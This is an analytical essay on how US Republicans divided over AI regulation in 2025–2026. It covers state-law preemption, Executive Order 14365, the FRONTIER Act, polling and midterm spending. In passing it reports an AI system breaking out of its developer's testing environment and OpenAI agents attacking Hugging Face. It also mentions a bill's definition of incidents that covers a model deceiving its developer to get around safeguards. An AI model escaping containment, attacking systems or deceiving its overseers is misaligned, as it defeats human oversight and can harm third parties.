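The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an attack on Humans First, equates constraining AI development with losing the race to China. This is also the administration's main argument, and it is a strong one against a prohibition that only Americans obey.

The argument does not work against a prohibition that both countries observe, and the October statement does not specify a country. In May 2026 Trump said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". But each country would need a way to check that the other was complying. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that became necessary. If those tools still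 had to be built then, governments had no dependable way to enforce a worldwide prohibition when Bannon signed the call for one in October 2025.

The signatories' distinction between useful tools and superintelligence can also be hard to apply. Officials could easily permit a narrow system for designing drugs, but the developer of a larger general-purpose model may not know until after training whether it will outperform people at most tasks. Officials would have to stop some projects that would have been harmless or allow some that turned out to be superintelligent.

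### Are the fears speculative?

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had dismissed talk of existential risk shortly before the statement appeared, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer. Stokes made a similar argument at greater length in his article on Bannon. He does not believe in superintelligence, and compared talk of summoning demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire. He also argued that nobody can know how close superintelligence is, and that AI researchers may be especially bad judges because they measure progress by benchmarks.

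The fears are speculative because nobody has seen a superintelligence. But if nobody can know how close it is, nobody can rule out that it is near, and a government that waits for certainty may have no time left to act. Senior people who build these systems signed the July statement, which weakens the idea that only outsiders and activists are worried. They may still be wrong, and some of them profit when people think their technology is powerful. But they asked the government for a way to slow their own work, which would be strange if they only wanted to sell it.

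### Are safety groups using conservatives?

The Dossier argues that Humans First is a front for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and calculation and has funded much AI safety work. It reports that the Center for AI Safety received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) adds Fox News's findings that an Illinois Green Party chapter helped organise one Humans First protest and that few people attended five of the group's protests.

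Much of this is well documented. Safety groups supplied the loan, the first staff and the private meetings, and Humans First started as a project for both the left and the right. This is good reason to doubt that Humans First began as a spontaneous conservative uprising. Curtis's article has a sponsorship problem too, because it promotes the Innovation Council, which campaigns for Trump's AI plan.

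The evidence does not show that safety groups gave Bannon or Allen their opinions. Bannon was telling his audience that AI "must be stopped" months before Humans First incorporated, and Allen had already written a book on the subject. The Dossier concedes that Bannon's and Beck's scepticism may be genuine, and says the organisers "harvested" their views. Allen told NBC News, in *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged."

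The suspicion that the allies have different aims is better founded. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A safety group may therefore recruit people by talking about work and children when its priority is preventing extinction. That would be deceptive if the group hid its priority, but the Future of Life Institute stated its priority in the first line of the October statement that Bannon signed.

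The Dossier also claims that the safety groups' real purpose is censorship. Most of the May letter's requests are for protection against weapons, hacking and fraud, not for rules on what chatbots may say. But the letter also lists threats to election integrity, and a future administration with the power to approve models could use that concern to demand changes to their political output. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting the tests to specific physical and security harms, but the letter does not propose this limit.

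## The second attempt to override state laws and the December 2025 executive order

Trump made no public statement on the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws before the Senate removed it in July 2025. When Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws in November, he publicly told Congress to pass the measure. The leaders gave up in early December, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

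### The defence bill

This time the leaders wanted to attach the override to the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress passes one every year, so it is a good vehicle for a provision that could not pass alone. David Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the drive, hoping to head off new regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

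Trump endorsed the idea on social media in November. He asked for "one Federal Standard" and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he wrote. But Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described the provision as overriding most state AI laws without adding any federal regulatory framework. Republican leaders considered combining it with rules on children's online safety, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025).

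NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* reported that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objected within hours of Trump's post. "Stripping states of jurisdiction to regulate AI is a subsidy to Big Tech," he wrote in a post quoted by StateScoop, adding that the measure would stop states from protecting people against online censorship. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also opposed the provision, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site. Marjorie Taylor Greene repeated her argument from the summer that states must keep the right to make their own laws on AI and all other matters.

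On 25 November, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders, predicting "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* reported that they were especially worried about children and said they would be unable to enforce existing state laws. More than 290 state lawmakers sent a separate letter, according to *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the provision.

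Congressional leaders had already decided not to let the dispute block the defence bill, according to *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025). On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republicans were looking for another. Josh Hawley responded, "Good. This is a terrible provision and should remain OUT", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

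Republican objections were only part of the reason the moratorium was removed from the defence bill. Unlike the summer's budget bill, a defence bill cannot pass the Senate without Democratic votes. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, opponents urged Senate Democrats to vote against the whole bill if it contained the moratorium. Because the provision could have failed in December without the Republican defections that decided the matter in July, when there were four, its removal is weaker evidence of Republican opinion than the summer defeat was.

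### Did Trump's endorsement reduce Republican opposition?

Outside Washington, it had little visible effect. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium in May, and 36 signed one in November. The number of state lawmakers who signed rose from 260 to more than 290. Both groups included Democrats, however, and nobody published a count of how many Republicans had changed their minds.

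The evidence on governors is harder to interpret. Seventeen Republican governors signed the June letter from Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues (2025), while The Washington Stand named only DeSantis and Sanders as opponents in November. Some of the others may have kept quiet to avoid contradicting the president. But the November campaign lasted only about two weeks, including Thanksgiving, which left little time to organise a joint letter.

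DeSantis, who had not signed the June letter, was a new public opponent, but he had been criticising Trump on other subjects for months. Greene had also fallen out with the president. Sanders's opposition is better evidence that Trump's endorsement had limited influence. She was once his press secretary, and she had signed the June letter and still opposed the provision after he asked for it.

Congress did not vote on the provision, so it is unclear how many senators Trump persuaded. His endorsement may also have made Democrats less willing to help. The letter from Markey's office cited it as proof that Trump was siding with large technology companies against the states. If the endorsement won over a few Republicans but hardened Democratic opposition, it could have left the provision no closer to passing.

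### What Trump ordered

A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked in November. According to a news story reprinted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025), Republican leaders asked Trump to delay it while they worked on the defence bill. After that effort failed, Trump announced a "ONE RULE" order, complaining that a company could not be expected to get 50 approvals every time it wanted to do something, StateScoop reported.

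Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes a "minimally burdensome" national framework the policy of the United States. Until Congress creates that framework, the order requires the administration to curb the states' "most onerous and excessive laws". Trump gave officials four main ways to do this.

Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

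The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of onerous state laws. The list had to include any law that required AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" or that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order named only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump said might force models to produce false results.

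The order's third method was to restrict federal funding. States had about $21 billion left over from the BEAD broadband programme after paying for their construction projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*. That was 42 times the $500 million in new money that Ted Cruz had offered states in June. The order makes a state with a listed law ineligible for the leftover money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also required other agencies to work out whether they could attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law might then have to promise not to enforce it while it received the grant.

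Finally, Trump directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its statute preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The theory is that a company obeying such a law deceives its customers, which federal law prohibits. The theory might hold for a law that made a chatbot give false answers to factual questions. It is harder to apply to software that ranks job applicants, because a ranking is a judgment about who would do the job well, and there may be no true answer for a state to alter.

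The order also directs Sacks and Michael Kratsios to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres (with some exceptions), or states' own purchase and use of AI. They could add other exemptions.

These exemptions apply only to the draft law. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the commerce secretary from putting one on the list. The administration might never do either, since it would hurt it politically, but a governor who wanted to protect such a law could not rely on the order's text.

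### What an executive order can do to a state law

An executive order directs federal officials and cannot cancel a state law. As Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026) explains, the Constitution makes federal law supreme, but federal law here means statutes, treaties and regulations that agencies adopt under powers Congress gave them. Companies therefore still had to obey state AI laws after Trump signed the order.

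Each part of the order depends on the courts or on powers granted by Congress. The task force must persuade a judge to strike down a state law. The commerce secretary can withhold broadband money only if the statute that created the programme allows it, and Congress had just declined to pass a funding condition of this kind. The FCC can preempt state laws only within the powers Congress gave it. An FTC policy statement gives the agency's view of a law, but courts will interpret that law for themselves.

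Much of the order depends on the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws. If the list includes Utah's disclosure law for generative AI, for example, Utah becomes ineligible for its share of the leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allows. The FCC also has 90 days from the day the department identifies the onerous laws to start its proceeding.

The department missed its deadline and had still not published the list when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) appeared in the firm's May newsletter. States therefore could not tell which of their laws might cost them money.

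Uncertainty can discourage legislators even without a list, but it did not stop all of them. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, and Connecticut required employers that report mass layoffs to state whether they were related to AI. Both states have Democratic legislatures, so these examples show that the order did not deter the administration's opponents, but not how it affected Republican states.

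### The Colorado case

The federal government first challenged a state AI law in court in April 2026, when the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado. The law required companies to prevent their AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Colorado's law was the only one the executive order had singled out.

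The department argued that Colorado's law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The law would hold a company responsible for unintentional differences in how its system affected racial groups or the sexes, and the department said companies would have to consider race and sex to avoid those differences. The law also exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

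Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block. In May the state replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to tell people when software has materially influenced a decision about them, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Litigation over what remained was continuing in late October.

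The lawsuit may not have caused Colorado to replace its law, though the administration could count the replacement as a success. Industry had criticised the original law since 2024, and Colorado had already delayed it. It is also hard to judge the order's prospects elsewhere from this case, because the equal-protection argument works only against laws on discrimination. The department would need another argument, such as interference with interstate commerce, to challenge California's rules on catastrophic risk or a state ban on companion chatbots for children.

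### What the White House and Blackburn proposed in 2026

In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, decide where companies build data centres, and control their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

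The distinction between developing and using AI exempted much of the state regulation that the 2025 moratorium would have covered. It also addressed several Republican complaints about children and local control. But under this distinction, Congress would override state laws on catastrophic risk, since those laws mainly regulate how companies build and test their most powerful models.

Marsha Blackburn proposed her own national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her 2025 position was consistent with accepting preemption in exchange for federal protections, but a governor who opposes federal override on principle would not have that reason to change sides.

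### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium despite his earlier warning against preempting "something with nothing". In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which paired preemption with federal rules. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats joined them.

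The draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not from regulating how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data. It would also replace safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Breaking the safety rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

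Many of these duties already existed in state law, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* showed. In some respects the states were stricter. If a developer discovered a serious safety incident that posed no immediate risk of death or injury, New York's law would give it three days to report the incident, while the federal draft would give it 15. But the draft went further in requiring the largest developers to hire federally licensed auditors to check whether their precautions were adequate.

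It can also be hard to tell whether a law regulates the development of AI or its use. A state could probably still require a chatbot company to tell users that they are talking to a machine. But if it required the company to train the model not to encourage self-harm, the company could argue that the state was regulating development. The forum expected such questions to go to regulators and courts.

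Safety groups liked the draft's federal duties more than its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would make the federal rules the maximum that states could require instead of the minimum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had signed Steve Bannon's letter to Trump the month before, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed preemption. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) judged the draft the best federal proposal so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

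### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors revised the safety part of their draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. The ban is narrower than one covering every law specifically about developing models, but Trahan's office gave no expiry date for it, while the June version would have expired after three years.

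The duties increase with a company's size. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when releasing it, and tell the government about critical safety incidents. These include loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in recent AI spending would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would have to give a licensed auditor continuing access to its records.

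The bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An auditor who finds such a risk must refer the matter to the secretary within three days. The secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without notifying the company first if the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, unless the secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. A company that ignored an order could pay up to $10 million a day for each violation. It could challenge the order at a hearing and then in court.

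Such an order could cover a company's internal use of a model, which Hawley's testing bill would allow to continue. The weakest part of the FRONTIER Act is its ordinary safety standard. Auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer could justify a great deal of risk by predicting new medicines and faster economic growth.

The Republican sponsors gave different reasons for accepting this exchange in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. Franklin emphasised that small companies would escape the heaviest rules. Obernolte wanted clear rules and protection from catastrophic risk. Houchin came closest to making loss of control the reason for the bill. She cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week,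 and said such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors".

The title of ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) states the group's verdict. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the original six sponsors. In September, House Republican leaders gave no sign that they would keep the chamber in session to work on AI. Even Obernolte doubted that more weeks in Washington would help.

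### Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar

Cruz moved further than anyone else in his party. He had sponsored a moratorium that offered no federal rules, but by September 2026 he was negotiating with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar over a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. It would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. These terms came from Reuters' sources, as reported in The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026), and the senators had not published a text.

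This may have been a way to win Democratic votes rather than a sign that Cruz had become much more worried about AI. Two attempts had shown that preemption could not pass alone, and federal safety rules were the obvious way to attract Democrats. Cruz described the aim narrowly, as dealing with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which come mostly from people misusing AI.

Thune spoke about the danger more directly. Asked whether AI threatened humanity's existence, he said it carried "potential consequential risks" and that guardrails for the most advanced models made sense, but he wanted a "light touch" and complained that some people always talked about the worst case (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Nine days later, he said that the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes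 Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*), though Trump's own posts had given little sign of that.

The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had also publicly raised concerns, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). The talks had stopped by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that the committee could not take up the bill until after the November election, when only the last weeks of this Congress would remain.

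## How far Republicans disagree about AI risk

Ted Cruz moved from backing a moratorium with no federal rules to negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, perhaps because he had become more worried about AI, needed Democratic votes, or both. The motives of most Republicans who have resisted the administration on AI are similarly uncertain, because one public act can have several motives. It helps to compare what each act required of them and what they risked by taking part.

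### The seven cases compared

| Case | What it asked of Republicans | How many took part | Cost to them | Trump's position at the time | Was loss of control a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium vote, July 2025 | Strike a ban on state AI laws | 52 of 53 senators; five had opposed it or cosponsored the amendment | Real for the first four to defect, almost none by the vote | No public statement | Not for the senators; Greene came close in the House |
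| House hearing and defence act, 2025 | Question witnesses; pass an annual act that included a committee on AGI | Eight attended; two asked about dangers in American systems | Almost none | For AI dominance; he signed the act | Yes, for Dunn and Moran |
| Hawley's speech, September 2025 | Criticise the AI industry's aims | One senator | Little, before a friendly audience | For AI dominance | No; he feared control by a small class |
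| Chatbot, liability and layoff bills, autumn 2025 | Sponsor a bill | Seven on chatbots by May 2026; only Hawley on the other two at introduction | Little on child safety, more on liability | For light regulation; he later exempted child safety from his draft law | No, though the liability bill covers unexpected behaviour |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Sponsor compulsory testing | Two senators | Opposing the industry and the administration's approach | For light regulation | Yes in the bill, no in the sponsors' statements |
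| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Sign a call for a prohibition | Bannon, Beck, Moore and others; organisers publicised no sitting Republican in Congress | No office at stake | For AI dominance | Yes in the text; Bannon spoke more about who holds power |
| Second attempt at preemption, late 2025 | Oppose overriding state laws | At least two governors, Hawley, Greene and some attorneys general | Contradicting the president in public | For the override | Not prominently |

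In the seven cases, no Republican in Congress had to cast a recorded vote for a rule aimed at loss of control of AI while the result was in doubt. Republicans took part in large numbers only when the outcome was already settled. When loss of control was part of the request, one or two members of Congress took part.

The chatbot and testing bills offer the fairest comparison, because Hawley led both with Richard Blumenthal. The chatbot bill had seven Republican sponsors and the testing bill had two, though Hawley called the testing bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The testing bill had the same two leaders and at least as much time to attract sponsors, so its subject is the most likely explanation for the gap. But the gap was even wider among Democrats.

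The table does not show whether Republicans doubted the risk or were being politically cautious. A bill to protect children from chatbots addresses a different danger and is also safer to support. A senator who did not sign on to the testing bill may have thought loss of control was science fiction, or may have believed in it but seen no point in annoying the White House over a bill that would not pass. Two later sources of evidence help distinguish these motives. Voters answer pollsters anonymously, so they can disagree with the president without consequences. And in September 2026, Trump took such a blunt position on AI risk that reporters could ask Republicans whether they agreed with it.

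### What Republican voters told pollsters

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of Republicans thought AI was developing "too fast", compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. Most people in both parties thought it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the same about economic growth and competition with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

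Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May 2026. It found that 43 per cent were very concerned and 40 per cent somewhat concerned that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" could exploit advanced AI to cause serious harm. Seventy-seven per cent supported a plan for the government to test advanced systems for national security risks before release. The question described the plan as one that President Trump was considering, which probably raised support among his own voters.

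The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of voters in the same survey preferred mandatory testing, 17 per cent preferred voluntary testing, and 12 per cent wanted companies to release models without any. Trump chose voluntary testing three weeks after the survey. The survey figures add up to 100, so voters may not have been able to answer that they were unsure, and the group that paid for the survey lobbies for testing. Still, 71 to 17 is a very large margin for wording to explain.

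Fox News polled registered voters of all parties in May. Nearly eight in ten thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and most put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Politico's *Poll* (2026), also from May, described Trump voters as more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris's voters but still sceptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

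These questions are mostly about misuse or regulation in general. The closest evidence on loss of control is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy pollster's report on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. In that survey, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The sample included 339 Republicans (AI Policy Institute, *AI Crosstabs*, 2026). Even if every other respondent wanted the switch, about 198 of the Republicans, or 58 per cent, must have wanted it too, though weighting could move that figure a little. So a majority of Republican voters probably supports the idea behind the kill-switch bill, which Nathaniel Moran sponsored with a Democrat.

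People can want an off switch for AI without believing that catastrophe is likely. YouGov found that 37 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were concerned that a technology would end the human race, though the question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons. The parties hardly differ on whether AI is risky for society. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2 per cent of Republicans and 85.2 per cent of Democrats thought it was. They differed by about 25 points in the AP-NORC poll on whether AI is moving too fast. Republican and Democratic voters therefore seem to disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about whether it should slow down.

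China is probably a large part of the reason. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported on a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. The same choice divided the witnesses at the House hearing in June 2025, and it is harder than anything in the AP-NORC questions because it involves weighing safety against the risk of falling behind.

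Two other national polls would make a cautious politician doubt how much these opinions matter, though I can't break down either poll by party here.

 

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, compared with 33 per cent who worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A senator who concentrates on terrorists and hackers therefore has concerns close to those of most of the public.

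### The "hoax" dispute of September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Sam Altman agreed with him that weekend. On Monday Trump replied that the idea of AI seizing control of the world or wiping out humanity was a "HOAX", along with "all other things bad", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

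Trump gave several reasons. He said that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. His point about Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". It suggests that Trump accepts some control over AI companies as long as the president exercises it, and objects mainly to rules that Congress would write.

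More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Kevin Cramer called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax." Ralph Norman of South Carolina also disagreed with the word "hoax", and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier". Norman and Van Drew are House members who usually stay close to Trump.

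John Kennedy of Louisiana went furthest. He raised "the Terminator risk", that AI could become something like an independent species that does not share human values and no longer works for people. Kennedy was describing loss of control, yet he had not signed Hawley's testing bill, which supports the idea that some Republicans stayed off the bill for reasons other than doubt about the risk.

Mike Johnson defended Trump by saying the president meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". But Trump's post had also dismissed "all other things bad". Johnson noted that the election was 49 days away and said the media had been whipped up over an invented catastrophe.

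Others questioned the motives behind the warnings. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Cruz said much of the warning looked like "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses that asked for regulation wanted less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for their own security products, though he also wanted them to focus their engineering on safety.

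Cruz thought AI companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors, while Trump thought the rules would ruin them. Cruz's view is more plausible, because compliance is often easier for a large company to afford than for a small one. But it is an argument about how to write the rules, and Congress could exempt small developers, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act tried to do. The companies' warnings could also be correct even if they are self-interested.

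David Sacks said, and Johnson repeated, that companies that think AI is moving too fast should slow themselves down (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Scott put the point more bluntly, saying that people with families should not build something that would kill them. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to those that do not, and the dangerous system may arrive almost as soon. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down and still refuse to go first. Altman asked for government help with coordination between countries for a similar reason.

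Contradicting Trump in September 2026 was politically riskier for a Republican than voting against the moratorium in July 2025, when he had said nothing about it in public. In that respect, the MS NOW interviews are better evidence of conviction than the 99 to 1 vote. But a dozen or so lawmakers are only about one in twenty of the Republicans in Congress, and reporters do not choose whom to interview at random. Senator Tillis said "It's not a hoax" without committing himself to any bill, and he wanted the industry to start by regulating itself.

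The election also gave candidates a reason to sound worried. Sargent (2026), in *Transcript*, argued that Trump's posts were damaging Republican efforts to appear concerned about AI. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, mocked "fearmongering" about AI at an event in March, according to Heartland Signal's *Mike Rogers falls for AI hoax seconds after dismissing tech fears* (2026). In September he said that Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development". He may have been responding to new evidence, since the attack on Hugging Face came between the two statements, but he was also running in a swing state.

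### Campaign money and the November results

Before the midterm elections, both sides tried to make AI policy matter to Republicans' careers. The industry's Leading the Future network has an arm for each party, and the Republican one is called American Mission. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Transformer reported that the network had raised more than $50 million by the early primaries in Texas and North Carolina.

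The industry's allies outspent Public First in the primaries, but by 6 November their opponents together had spent more than they had. AI-focused committees had spent $72.3 million by then, of which Gage attributes $27.9 million to the industry's allies and $44.4 million to groups that favour safety rules or oppose the companies on populist grounds. Gage lists right-wing populists as a separate faction, and they were not among the three factions that spent heavily. Bannon's allies could offer an audience, but a Republican who supported AI safeguards and needed campaign money had to get it from groups like Public First, whose donors include Anthropic.

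*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's committees were changing tactics by late October because of a backlash in both parties. The change did not help them much. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, and their largest bet of the general election failed, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counted $250 million in combined spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries' committees. Their candidates won the safe seats, but most of the money spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

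Those defeats do not show that voters punished Republicans for supporting the AI industry. Democrats won both chambers by wide margins, including races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, so a Republican in a close race was likely to lose regardless of who paid for the advertisements. Measuring the effect of industry backing would require comparing Republicans the industry backed with similar Republicans it did not back.

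Analysts disagree about how much AI influenced the vote. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that opposition to data centres shaped important races, and Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The poll is compatible with Hashim's judgement, because a voter who disliked data centres and already planned to vote Democratic could truthfully call them a major factor.

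The ballot measures gave a clearer result, with voters going against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures about data centres in ten states. But they were deciding about power lines, water and electricity bills. Someone who votes against a data centre may have no opinion about superintelligence, and a company that loses one site can build elsewhere.

What Republican dissenters can do next depends partly on the election results. Hashim's early count gave Democrats as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. If those numbers hold and Democrats stay united, they need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Basu expected Trump to veto any serious regulation, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. That would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted. The seven Republicans who sponsored the chatbot bill would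 be enough to end debate if all of them were still in the Senate, but not to override a veto. The testing bill's two Republican sponsors would be too few for either.

### Vance and other possible candidates for 2028

The next presidential primary may show whether Republican voters care enough about AI to choose a candidate based on it. Among the likely contenders, JD Vance is the most closely tied to the administration's policy. In Paris he emphasized AI's opportunities over its dangers and argued that safety rules often protect large companies. Marco Rubio signed the introduction to the Action Plan. Both would inherit Trump's record on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of the issue, though the figure among Republicans was presumably much lower.

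Josh Hawley, who has sponsored bills on testing, liability, children and jobs, offers the sharpest contrast. Ron DeSantis has objected mainly to federal override and to favours for technology companies, so he could oppose Vance on AI without proposing any federal safety law. Cruz has taken more than one side. He accused the companies of rent-seeking in the same month he was negotiating over federal power to block their models.

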